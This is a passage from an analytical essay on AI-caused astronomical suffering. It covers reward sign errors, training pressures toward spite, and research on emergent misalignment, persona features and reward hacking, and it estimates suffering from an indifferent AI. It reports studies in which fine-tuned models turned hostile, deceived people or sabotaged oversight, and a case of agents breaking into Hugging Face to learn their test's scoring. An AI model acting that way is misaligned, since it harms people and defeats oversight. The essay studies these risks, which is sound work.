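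The design would also limit what an AI could do. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a fictional set of rules for building a powerful AI in an emergency, includes Yudkowsky's principle among many other rules. Under these rules, the AI takes on only tasks with a fixed scope, stops at the first adequate solution, and never models other minds in detail. The text says it would be better not to build such a machine at all. A company that sells an assistant for writing, teaching or medical advice could hardly accept the rule about other minds, because customers want the assistant to understand them.

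Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further and give AI no values of its own. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues for an AI that defers entirely to its human operators and does not mind if they change it or shut it down. According to the interview's introduction, no AI company is working on this. If an error reversed the goal of such an AI, it would resist its operators and might kill them, but it would have no particular reason to keep them in pain. If it worked as intended, though, it would obey even a cruel operator.

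### Can anyone invert a modern AI?

SignFlip describes a hypothetical AI with two parts, a formula for what is good and a planner that looks for the best way to achieve it. Today's language models have no such formula. Any values they have depend on billions of numbers learned in training, and changing the sign of one would not turn a kind model into a cruel one.

A sign can flip during training. The reward is a number, as it was in 2019, and developers often store human judgements as pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Swapping the two throughout the data would teach the model to prefer every worse answer. Written instructions are less vulnerable to this kind of error. If a developer left out the word "not" in a long document about how an AI should behave, a capable language model could probably tell from the rest that it was a mistake. A training algorithm makes whatever earned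 a reward more likely, whether or not the reward was a mistake.

A reversed reward would teach the model only about the situations that the ratings cover. Most chatbot ratings assess whether answers are accurate, polite and safe, so a model trained on the reverse would probably be wrong, rude and willing to help criminals. The ratings don't cover what to do with the resources of a galaxy. To become an agent that values suffering, the model would have to go from giving bad answers to valuing people's suffering for its own sake. Experiments covered in the next section found that narrow training can sometimes produce much broader cruel behaviour, so this could happen, but a reversed reward does not guarantee it.

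A sign error would be a more literal danger if developers built an AI around an explicit goal and a powerful planner. But for the error to produce the opposite of human values, the goal would have to describe human welfare accurately, and as one participant in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* observed, nearly everything else about the AI would have to work perfectly. Developers capable of that would probably also check that the sign was correct.

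Suppose, using invented numbers, that some AI will eventually control vast resources, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a sign error affects its training, a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody corrects such an error before the AI takes control, and a 1 in 10 chance that an uncorrected error leaves it with a lasting goal of more suffering. The probability of SignFlip is then one in a million, which is twice the break-even probability in Case A but only 1/500 of the break-even probability in Case B. If a reversed reward nearly always produced a mess of bad habits instead, and the chance of a lasting goal were 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10, the probability of SignFlip would be well below break-even in Case A too.

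## Does AI training produce spite or cruelty?

Training could give an AI a wish to harm others even without a cruel owner or a reversed reward. Training tends to reinforce behaviour that earns a high score, and harming others sometimes does. Researchers have worked out in theory when this should happen. Experimenters have also found that teaching a language model one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it hostile to people in general. It is less clear whether such a model wants anything, let alone suffering.

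### How training could select for spite

Macé and colleagues describe four mechanisms, and the most direct is competition. If developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead of the others, an agent can succeed by dragging its rivals down. Suppose agents A and B have 10 points each, and either can pay 1 point to cost the other 3:

| | B does nothing | B harms A |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 9 |
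| A harms B | A 9, B 7 | A 6, B 6 |

Whatever B does, harming B lowers A's own score by 1 and improves A's score relative to B's by 2. Training that rewards each agent's own score will therefore teach them to leave each other alone, while training that rewards only the difference between their scores will teach both to attack, and each will finish with 6 points.

The reward need not be purely relative. If A's reward is its own score minus λ times B's score, harming B changes the reward by

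$$-1 + 3\lambda$$

which is positive once λ exceeds one third. The number of rivals also matters. If A's reward is its lead over the average of n rivals, harming one of them changes the reward by -1 + 3/n. That is a gain of 2 with one rival and half a point with two, but nothing with three, and a loss with more. Large tournaments therefore favour this kind of spite less, unless one attack can hurt many rivals or only first place counts and the victim is the closest competitor.

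Relative scoring is harmless when the competitors can't affect each other. For example, developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, and neither answer can make the other worse. The danger is in training agents together in games, markets or negotiations, where one agent can raise its relative score by making another do worse.

Even in that game, an agent that attacks may only want to win. As long as attacking helps, it behaves exactly like an agent that wants its rival to lose, so training on the score can't distinguish between the two goals. Losing points also isn't suffering, so the game is a better argument that training produces spite than that it produces sadism.

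Spite can also benefit an agent because rivals give way to one that is clearly willing to fight even at harm to itself. Macé and colleagues point out that in theoretical models this advantage disappears when nobody can observe an agent's preferences, since a hidden willingness to fight doesn't deter rivals.

An AI could instead learn spite by imitating people. People often retaliate even when they gain nothing from it, and an AI trained to copy them might learn a preference for retaliation because that is the simplest way to predict their behavior. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss, so an AI that imitates them could learn to treat partners as enemies.

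The remaining mechanism is a failure to generalise, in which a small pressure towards punishment grows into something much worse. Suppose agents in training learn to cooperate because each would punish a cheat forever. If the threat works, nobody cheats and the punishment never happens, so training gives no signal about how harsh it should be. An agent that would punish for a day earns the same reward as one that would punish for a million years, and their behaviour differs only when somebody cheats.

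### From insecure code to hostility

The best evidence that training can accidentally produce malice comes from an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature*, the examples were 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

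Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but answered innocuous questions by bringing up enslaving humans, taking expired medication and killing one's husband. The refusal suggests that the training had not simply disabled the model's safeguards.

The controls are more informative than the headline figure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, notes that the effect did not arise when the examples contained secure code, or when insecure code was presented as educational. Writing flawed code for a security lesson is reasonable, but slipping the same flaws into an unsuspecting person's work suggests ill will, which the model seems to have learned along with the flaws.

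*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect well beyond code. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

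The same team then trained a reasoning model using only a reward for wrong answers, with no examples, and it still became misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it carries very little information about how to be malicious. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already contained some representation of a malicious character, which the reward brought out.

The effect has held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent and misaligned. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects gave such answers at most 0.5% of the time.

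These percentages don't measure cruelty. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows intent to harm or control humans, or promotes anything illegal or unethical, so the bank robbery counts. Some answers expressed hostility, but none of these studies reports how many expressed a wish for anyone to suffer.

### Villains inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into millions of features. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most after the bad training and tested each by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

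The most powerful of the ten, the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Six of the others involve sarcasm or satire. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

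This suggests an explanation based on the characters a model learns to predict from human writing, who include heroes, liars, cynics and murderers. Training the model to give bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because that is an easy way to make the training examples more likely. Those characters are also more likely to favor enslaving humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by locating the relevant part of the network before any bad training and comparing it with randomly chosen parts of the same size.

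Researchers can also look for a specific trait using "persona vectors", a 2025 method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait and automatically extracts a corresponding direction in the model's activity. Steering a model along the direction for "evil" makes it act out that trait, and measuring how far a training example pushes along this direction can flag the example before training. But the direction reflects everything associated with the word "evil", so a model that moves along it might be becoming cruel, or merely more ambitious or dishonest.

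Suffering rarely seems to be these characters' main concern. Most of the features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment involve pursuing power and control. In one model, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after bad training, and the answers proposed cruel plans in cynical language. Another model generated the claim that the whole world should worship it. Features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect.

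Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered a Llama model towards Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model became much more exploitative, aggressive and callous, but could still work out what other people felt. Humans with these traits show a similar pattern, which is closer to indifference than to cruelty. Berg and Lulla did not steer the model towards sadism.

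### Cheating on tests

No sensible developer would train a product on deliberately bad medical advice. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, is a more realistic source of trouble because it can happen without the developer intending it.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of reward hacking. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that they found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions. Standard alignment training then made the model safe in chat-like conversations, but it remained misaligned when carrying out tasks as an agent. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Like insecure code in Betley's experiment, cheating made the model worse in other ways only while it implied bad character.

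Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. Their models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on the test for broad misalignment, although the toxic persona feature was more active. Neither result shows that cheating leads models to value suffering, and deception and sabotage are useful for many goals.

The most serious known case of AI agents harming outsiders also looks like disregard. Agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and their most common reason for joining in was to learn how their test was scored, according to Greenblatt's inquiry with the evaluation group METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

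### Do ordinary models hurt others on purpose?

A few studies have tested models for spite in games. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a match in which Qwen-3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, began by cooperating. When its opponent made an aggressive move, it responded by giving up four points of its own to reduce the opponent's score. Relative scoring would reward this choice. But this is a single match, chosen to illustrate the behaviour, and the model may have assumed that the aim was to beat the other player.

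*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no sign of revenge when models played ten rounds of a game much like Fehr and Gächter's, in which players can pay to punish one another. The correlation between how much punishment a model received and how much it dealt out in the next round stayed between -0.13 and 0.13. Some models punished generous players, which looks spiteful, but they did so from the first round, targeting whoever had contributed most conspicuously. The option to punish raised final contributions among humans by about 12 tokens out of a possible 20, but slightly lowered them among the models.

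These models harmed others without a grudge and apparently without much of a plan, so their behavior is hard to describe as vengeance or deterrence. It could be a crude imitation of how players act in such games, and it is far from a stable desire to see anyone lose.

Models may also work less hard for harmful ends. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts after learning that the work would have harmful consequences. Judges preferred these texts to ones written for an ordinary competition only 40.5% of the time, and only 30% of the time for grant abstracts. Indifferent models should have scored close to 50%, and models that wanted the harm would presumably have scored higher. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, so the result is weak evidence of what a model would do in cases its training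 didn't cover.

### Playing a villain or wanting harm

Emergent misalignment has two possible explanations. The model may be playing a villain, one of many roles it learned from human writing. Or training may have given it a lasting preference for harm, which it would pursue in any role. Both explanations predict hostile answers to open-ended questions, so asking more of these questions won't show which is correct.

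The comic tone, the sarcasm and the effect of the "educational" label all suggest that the model is playing a role. So does its inconsistency, since a model that gives malicious answers one time in five gives acceptable ones the rest of the time. The behaviour is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and removed nearly all its misaligned answers by training it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well.

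But the models do not all take on the same persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad examples and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The copies trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, always chose the aligned one. All six copies still gave harmful answers. When asked each question ten times, the copy trained on bad legal advice gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions.

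A model's self-description is poor evidence for either reading. A model playing a villain would call itself a villain even if it had no insight into its own goals. A model that acts badly and calls itself aligned might be playing a hypocrite, or might have learned the bad behaviour without learning to describe it. Weckauff and colleagues found early signs of the second explanation. The model's activity when it does harm seems to vary almost independently of its activity when it assesses itself.

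Some evidence suggests that the change is more than acting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared emergently misaligned models with models trained to play historical figures such as Darwin. The researchers had each model assert a false claim that suited it, then told it that many experts disagreed. The Llama model trained on historical characters defended its claims 14% of the time, while the emergently misaligned version did so 56% of the time. The researchers also examined the models' internal activity with a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. In the misaligned version, false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, moved noticeably towards "true" on the probe, while the historical characters' false beliefs hardly moved.

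Sturgeon and colleagues infer that role-play selects a character, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. A different method of character training complicates this. Models trained with it defended their characters' beliefs 62% of the time, which suggests that a role can become quite deep if developers train it thoroughly enough. The study also measured beliefs, not preferences, and someone can sincerely believe that an atrocity never happened without wanting another one.

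*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a third reading, that bad training may damage the model's ability to keep its characters apart, so that villainous traits leak into the assistant. It proposes repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires as each of its characters would have done before. If the assistant still turned harmful, the collapse could not be the cause. This experiment would test how the harmful behaviour arises, but it would not show whether any that remained was a role or a lasting preference.

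### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate a role from a preference, researchers would have to make looking wicked and causing suffering come apart. Suppose a misaligned model schedules treatment at a hospital and can choose among four timetables, all described in the same neutral way except for one silly name:

| Timetable | Cost | Time patients spend in pain | Who would favour it |
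|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100 | Short | A model doing its job |
| Wasteful | 110 | Short | A model that has learned to do bad work |
| Theatrical, in a ward called "the Dungeon" | 110 | Short | A model putting on a show of villainy |
| Painful | 110 | Long | A model that wants patients to suffer |

A model that had only learned to do bad work should choose the wasteful timetable and the painful one about equally often. If it chose the painful one far more often, even as it had to give up more to do so, that would be evidence that it was aiming to cause pain.

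The researchers would then give the model the same choice as it played, in turn, a kind nurse, a bored clerk and a character with no name, and compare the results with those of an ordinary model told to play a villain. If the preference is lasting rather than part of a role, it should survive these changes and reappear in long tasks where nobody seems to be watching. A harder version of the test would let the model influence its own retraining, because an agent with a preference has a reason to preserve it.

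One weakness of the test is that a capable model might realise the hospital was not real. If it wanted actual suffering, it would then have no reason to choose the painful timetable, and good reason to hide what it wanted. A negative result would therefore be weaker evidence than a positive one.

An AI that ran a galaxy's computers while permanently playing a torturer would hurt as many minds as one that sincerely wanted to hurt them. But an s-risk of this kind would take steady work over a very long time, and a character that appears in a fifth of conversations and disappears after 200 corrections is too unstable for that. The villains that models learn to play also seem more interested in ruling people than in hurting them, so much of the harm they did with real power might count as indifference rather than cruelty.

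This could change as developers train models to act on their own for longer. A commenter on *A case for model persona research* argues that extensive practice at agentic tasks, where a model sees the results of its own actions, pushes it away from playing arbitrary characters and towards one central self. If that is right, a malicious character that was present during this shift might become more permanent. The essay itself raises the opposite possibility, that strong enough optimisation would override such traits. We can't tell from present experiments which would happen in a much more capable system.

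These findings make one argument for the rarity of cruel goals look weaker, because bad training gave the models recognisably human vices, directed at people, rather than random goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on this concern, and the Center would rather that a misaligned AI were indifferent to people than malicious.

### Reducing spite, and two warnings

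The simplest remedy for competitive spite is to reward agents for how well they do instead of for how far ahead they finish. If developers need relative scores, they can add a bonus for the rival's success. In the game above, an agent rewarded for its lead gains 2 by attacking. A bonus of μ times the rival's score reduces that gain to 2 - 3μ, so attacking lowers the agent's reward once μ exceeds two thirds. Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, filtering vengeful examples out of human data, and searching for situations that provoke an AI into spite so that training can penalise that behaviour.

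It is uncertain whether any of this would work in an AI that had escaped its developers' control. If the AI's final goals develop from motives it acquires early in training, developers would have to predict which motives a given environment produces and what those motives turn into. If early motives don't matter, a less competitive reward helps only if the AI comes to want something like that reward, rather than pretending to during training.

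Remedies for emergent misalignment are more developed. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared, so it could serve as an early warning. The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on inoculation prompting, in which developers request the bad behaviour during training so that the behaviour implies nothing about the model's character. Changing the text used in pretraining seems to offer less protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), some models pretrained on text with extra examples of well-behaved AI behaved better at first, but all four models in the study became misaligned after training on bad advice.

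Anthropic's experience with reward hacking is a reason not to trust a quick fix. If alignment training can make a model polite in conversation while it still misbehaves as an agent, the training could hide the problem from a developer who checks only conversations.

Jim Buhler, who writes about s-risks, also warns that trying to reduce sadism could spread it by drawing attention to it. Very few agents would think of creating astronomical suffering for its own sake, and discussing the idea could give it to someone who hadn't. Language models could pick it up directly, because they learn from what people write about AI. Vetter and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. They traced the harmful features to web pages about villains and domination, but training on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, while training on question-and-answer examples that another model had written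 from the same material did. Stories about cruel AI may therefore teach a model what a cruel character is like without being enough to make it act like one.

Buhler's other warning is that making sadism rarer could worsen other sources of s-risk. Macé and colleagues consider, for example, that rivals might offer worse terms to an AI they no longer expect to retaliate. They think this effect would be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is and may have committed themselves before finding out. It would be smaller still if developers removed the AI's desire for suffering but left it willing to impose limited penalties on those who exploit it.

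## How much suffering would an indifferent AI cause?

An indifferent AI causes suffering only when doing so helps it achieve another goal, so the amount depends on how often sentient minds are the most useful tool for a job. In Case A such an AI caused a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, and in Case B a thousandth. Which case is closer to the truth depends on what the AI could gain from minds that suffer and how many it would need.

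### Factory farming as a precedent

Factory farming is the closest present-day example of suffering caused by indifference. According to West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, the meat industry kills about 70 billion land animals each year, including about ten billion in the United States, or roughly 30 for every American.

The animals' misery is a by-product of cheap production, and West describes people in general as "not evil, just lazy". If meat grown from cells tasted as good as meat from animals and cost less, most of these farms would close, and nobody would pay to keep them open just to make animals suffer. Some people torture animals for pleasure, but there is no mass market for that.

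The precedent of factory farming may understate the danger from AI, because people have some empathy. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2018), Sotala noted that many people object to factory farming and work hard to reform it. An AI without anything like empathy would have no such motive to reduce the suffering it causes. Humans evolved empathy partly because they raise children and depend on one another, and neither reason applies to an AI that controls everything.

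In another way, the precedent may overstate the danger. Animals had already evolved to feel pain before people farmed them, and until recently meat could only come from an animal's body. Where people wanted work instead of meat, machines often replaced sentient workers. Tractors replaced horses, and Sotala and Gloor note that industry reduced the demand for slaves. An AI that designed its own workers could likewise leave out pain if they worked as well without it.

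### Simulations run for information

An AI that deals with people, or expects to meet other civilisations, benefits from predicting what they will do, so it might simulate people who can feel, as in the earlier example of mindcrime. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent life arises, and so whether to expect rivals in space. Most of the simulated people would have ordinary troubles, while some would live through wars and famines. A simulation of evolution would include half a billion years of suffering by wild animals.

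But these simulations would need only a tiny part of a star's capacity. About 10^11 people have ever lived. If a star can support 10^25 minds, running a hundred billion simultaneous copies of everyone who has ever lived would use only a thousandth of its capacity.

Simulating evolution would take more computing power. Perhaps 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each has 200,000 neurons, simulating them takes about as much computing power as simulating 2 × 10^13 humans. Simulating 500 million years of insect life in 500 years would take about two millionths of the computing power one star could support. For a billion such histories, each on a different imaginary planet, the AI would need about 2,000 stars, or a fifty-millionth of a galaxy. It could then send the results to every other galaxy it controlled, so the more territory it had, the smaller the fraction it would need to answer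 any particular question.

Tomasik expects this kind of research to be a major source of suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he argues that brains and ecosystems may be too complex to study with simple models, so an AI might have to simulate them in fine detail and in large numbers. He relies on Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the quickest way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step.

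Irreducibility is a problem for exact predictions, but an AI would seldom need those. Meteorologists make useful forecasts without tracking every molecule of air, and pollsters predict elections without simulating voters' brains. A superintelligence would presumably be better than either at finding shortcuts.

The chance that an AI would never stop simulating minds is harder to dismiss. Tomasik imagines an AI that puts all its resources into physics research, in case some discovery would serve its goal astronomically better than anything else it could do. Most such research would hurt nobody, but he allows that a few questions might require enormous numbers of painful simulations. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that an AI would simulate minds indefinitely with a hundredth of its resources, the average f for simulations is 10^-4, which is 5,000 times what the billion histories would need in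 a single galaxy.

### Experiments and wildlife

An AI might also experiment on minds, to design better workers or to learn how a rival thinks. It could keep some humans and animals as specimens, or alter a simulated brain one part at a time to see what changes. It would have no reason to use anaesthesia unless that improved the results. The suffering could be intense, because finding out how much a mind can endure means pushing it to its limit. However, a laboratory needs far fewer subjects than an economy needs workers, so f would be small.

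An indifferent AI would gain almost nothing by spreading wildlife to other planets. It would be more likely to take ecosystems apart for their materials, perhaps after saving a few samples. An AI that filled other worlds with animals would probably have learned to love nature from humans.

Living planets use little of a star's energy. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could put a biosphere around every star and still have nearly all of the energy left for computers. Hunger, disease and fear are common in the wild, and a thousand such planets would contain more suffering than Earth ever has. But this would be negligible compared with the suffering the same stars could support, unless the AI also simulated the animals.

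### Workers that learn through pain

An AI spread across a galaxy would need machines everywhere to mine, build, repair and calculate. Some of these could be "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger system, either robots or software, that can suffer. This route is the most likely to have a large f, because the number of machines grows with the territory.

Pain teaches an animal that touches a flame not to do it again. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since evolution found it, and that an efficient AI might therefore use it too. They also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative and positive emotions have different functions. Fear and anger prompt a specific response, such as running or attacking, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that controlled its workers centrally might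 benefit from quick responses but have little use for workers with friends and resources of their own. Its workers could then feel much fear and almost no joy.

Workers would probably suffer far less than the maximum, because constant agony would make most of them useless, but their suffering might not be mild. Bostrom points out that in an economy of computer copies of human brains, anxious workers might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy even though they spend most of their time working. But as Sotala and Gloor point out, his forecast depends on what is profitable also being good for the workers. Competition could also drive out owners who accept lower output in order to treat workers kindly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes a similar scenario of Bostrom's, in which agents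 built purely to compete replace those that care about fun and friendship.

Evolution is a poor guide to what an engineer would do, however. It could only modify the animals that already existed, and it could not copy what one animal had learned into the brain of another. An AI could train one robot and then make a billion that already knew everything it had learned, so a pain that was useful only for learning would happen once. (Copying would make things worse if the finished robot still suffered as it worked, since the AI would then have a billion suffering robots.)

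Workers also need to notice damage, but this need not hurt. A phone shuts itself down when it overheats, and few people think it is in pain. In his interview, Sotala mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise pain but do not mind it. This shows that even a human brain can register pain without suffering from it. But people with the condition often fail to protect themselves from injury, which suggests that minding pain helps people avoid harm. An engineer would have to protect a robot in another way, such as with a rule that pulls its arm away at a certain temperature.

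Leaving pain out would be harder if the workers were copies of human brains. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imaginary company that owns such a copy, called Emma. The company could disable her pain centre from the start, but this would probably damage her ability to function. The company would also have more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself, since appearances trouble customers and regulators. An indifferent AI in sole control would not need to worry about customers or regulators.

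Agarwal and Edelman (2020) expect engineers designing AI from scratch to try to make autonomous systems conscious if consciousness helps with learning and controlling behaviour. They outline two ways to do this without making the systems suffer, one drawn from philosophical work on the self and the other from reinforcement learning (training by reward). If either worked, it would show that a capable, conscious worker need not suffer. However, an indifferent AI would adopt the painless design only if it were at least as efficient as the painful one.

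### What the routes add up to

The figures in the next table are invented, but they follow the reasoning above. Workers get a large f and a low d, experiments get a small f and a high d, and the figure for simulations includes the chance that the AI never stops.

| Activity | What the AI gains | f | d | f × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital workers | Labour | 10^-2 | 10^-3 | 10^-5 |
| Simulated people and ecosystems | Predictions | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 10^-6 |
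| Experiments on minds | Knowledge of how minds work | 10^-6 | 10^-1 | 10^-7 |
| Wildlife on planets | Almost nothing | 10^-10 | 10^-3 | 10^-13 |

The total is about 1.1 × 10^-5, 11 times the figure in Case A and about 1/90 of that in Case B. If the chance of an indifferent AI is 50%, as before, it contributes 5.6 × 10^-6 of the physical maximum. The AI devoted to suffering contributed 10^-5 in both cases, so on these numbers the two sources contribute similar amounts.

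The total depends almost entirely on the workers. If they felt nothing, it would fall to 1.1 × 10^-6, almost exactly Case A. If a tenth of all resources went to workers who suffered at a hundredth of the maximum density, it would rise to 10^-3, which is Case B. Whether the AI stops simulating once it knows enough matters much less, because removing the simulations altogether would lower the total by only 9%.

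The Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons to expect an indifferent AI to cause a lot of suffering. An AI whose goals include no concern for suffering would create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit". Suffering could also be useful in many ways, and only one of them has to benefit the AI for it to cause suffering. The Center adds that natural selection, which also operates without regard for welfare, produced vast numbers of suffering animals, but considers this weak support.

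The many possible routes to suffering are a good reason to think that an indifferent AI would cause some, but a much weaker reason to think that f or d is large, because ten uses of suffering that each add 10^-9 come to only 10^-8. The AI's lack of restraint matters more. A human owner might accept slightly worse robots to spare them pain, but an indifferent AI would not, so f and d would be as high as efficiency required. They would be no higher, because the AI would have no reason to add suffering that gained it nothing. Indifferent AIs are the most probable kind, but that affects only p, which the calculation already sets at one half.

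West presents the opposite case, that better technology should move us away from suffering because people cause it only when it saves them effort, and the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve it. People are also willing to make a small effort to prevent suffering, and technology will keep lowering the effort required.

The last two steps don't apply to an AI that will make no effort to prevent suffering, so f depends on whether the most efficient methods involve suffering. If they don't, f could fall almost to zero. The history of machinery suggests that they don't for physical work, since an engine is stronger than a horse and never tires. This is less clear for thinking, because the only systems we know to have both general intelligence and consciousness are animals, and nobody has shown which parts of their minds an equally capable machine could do without.

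### Which computations can suffer?

The simpler the programs that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent AI would run by accident. Tomasik sees no sharp boundary between humans and the simplest subroutines, only differences in complexity. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), he argues that even the programs of the time that learned from rewards and punishments mattered morally, though only very slightly. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger takes a much narrower view, holding that suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, a representation that a mind has of itself.

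On the broad view, almost all of an AI's computing might involve some suffering, so f could approach 1, but d would probably be very low. If the AI's ordinary computing produced suffering at a hundred-thousandth of the maximum density, it would add 10^-5, as much as the workers in the table. Any such figure is very uncertain because we don't know how to count these minds. *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) considers whether systems as ordinary as automated stock trading might be slightly conscious, and leaves it to future generations to decide whether they matter and how to count them.

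On the narrow view, an AI could run any number of workers that had no self-model and felt nothing. Detailed simulations of people would still suffer, because a close enough copy of a person's mind would include the self-model. Mindcrime would then be the main source of suffering even though it used few resources, and the total would be close to Case A.

Studies of present AI systems do little to answer this question. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces drives and feelings to biological evolution and concludes that language models have no equivalent. The Posthumanist's *When Will Enough Be Enough?* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety and its collaborators found "functional" pleasure and pain in AI models, meaning positive and negative states that affect the models' behaviour. This finding doesn't show that the models suffer, because a state can affect behaviour as pain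 does without anyone feeling it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers minds that are conscious but never feel good or bad, as well as highly capable agents that experience nothing. An indifferent AI's workers could be of either kind.

### AI aligned with flawed human values

An AI could also have recognisably human values and still neglect most of the minds it affected. It might care only about humans and treat animals and software as people treat livestock. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds tried to make its creatures happy but had a slightly wrong idea of what happiness is, whereas this one would understand that the animals and software were miserable and give that little weight. Their suffering would still be a by-product, so this case belongs under indifference.

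Tomasik compared such a future with one shaped by an AI with alien goals. He calls his estimates made up, and they are in arbitrary units of suffering:

| Source of suffering | AI with alien goals | AI with humanlike values |
|---|---|---|
| Subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | – |
| Simulations valued for their own sake | – | 100 |
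| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | 3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | 15 |
| Ways of enlarging the physical universe | 100 | 70 |
| Undiscovered ways to reduce suffering | – | -50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

The totals are too close to show which future is worse, but the reasons behind the entries are useful. Human empathy lowers the humanlike AI's figure for experiments, because people would want to make them less painful. Its figure for subroutines is still higher, because humans want rich experiences that take computing power for as long as they last, while paperclips need no more computing once they are made. The humanlike AI also runs simulations, such as violent games with conscious monsters, because people enjoy them. Even a pleasant simulation, such as a party, might include suffering that nobody thinks about, like that of insects caught by spiders on the ceiling.

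Sadists account for only 15 of the 278 units of suffering in the second column, or about 5%, before the reduction of 50. Few other sources give numbers for both deliberate cruelty and by-products. The comparison is weak evidence about their true sizes, since the numbers are invented and the list leaves out the danger of a near miss, which Tomasik discusses separately.

The table also attributes four times as much suffering to research as to subroutines under the alien AI, while the earlier calculation attributed far more to workers than to simulations. The earlier calculation seems more plausible for an AI that controls many galaxies, because such an AI can reuse its findings everywhere but needs new workers in each place. Tomasik's ordering could still be right for an AI that is early in its expansion or never finishes its research.

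Sotala and Gloor give a historical example of how values can override concern for pain. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from the wrong period, or gave too much weight to the wrong part of our values, might make similar choices for trillions of minds.

They also show that an AI could care about all suffering and still cause a great deal of it. Bostrom has estimated that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives, so about 3 × 10^21 would be lost in a year. An AI maximising the surplus of happiness over suffering might therefore send out robots that suffer if designing painless ones would take another year.

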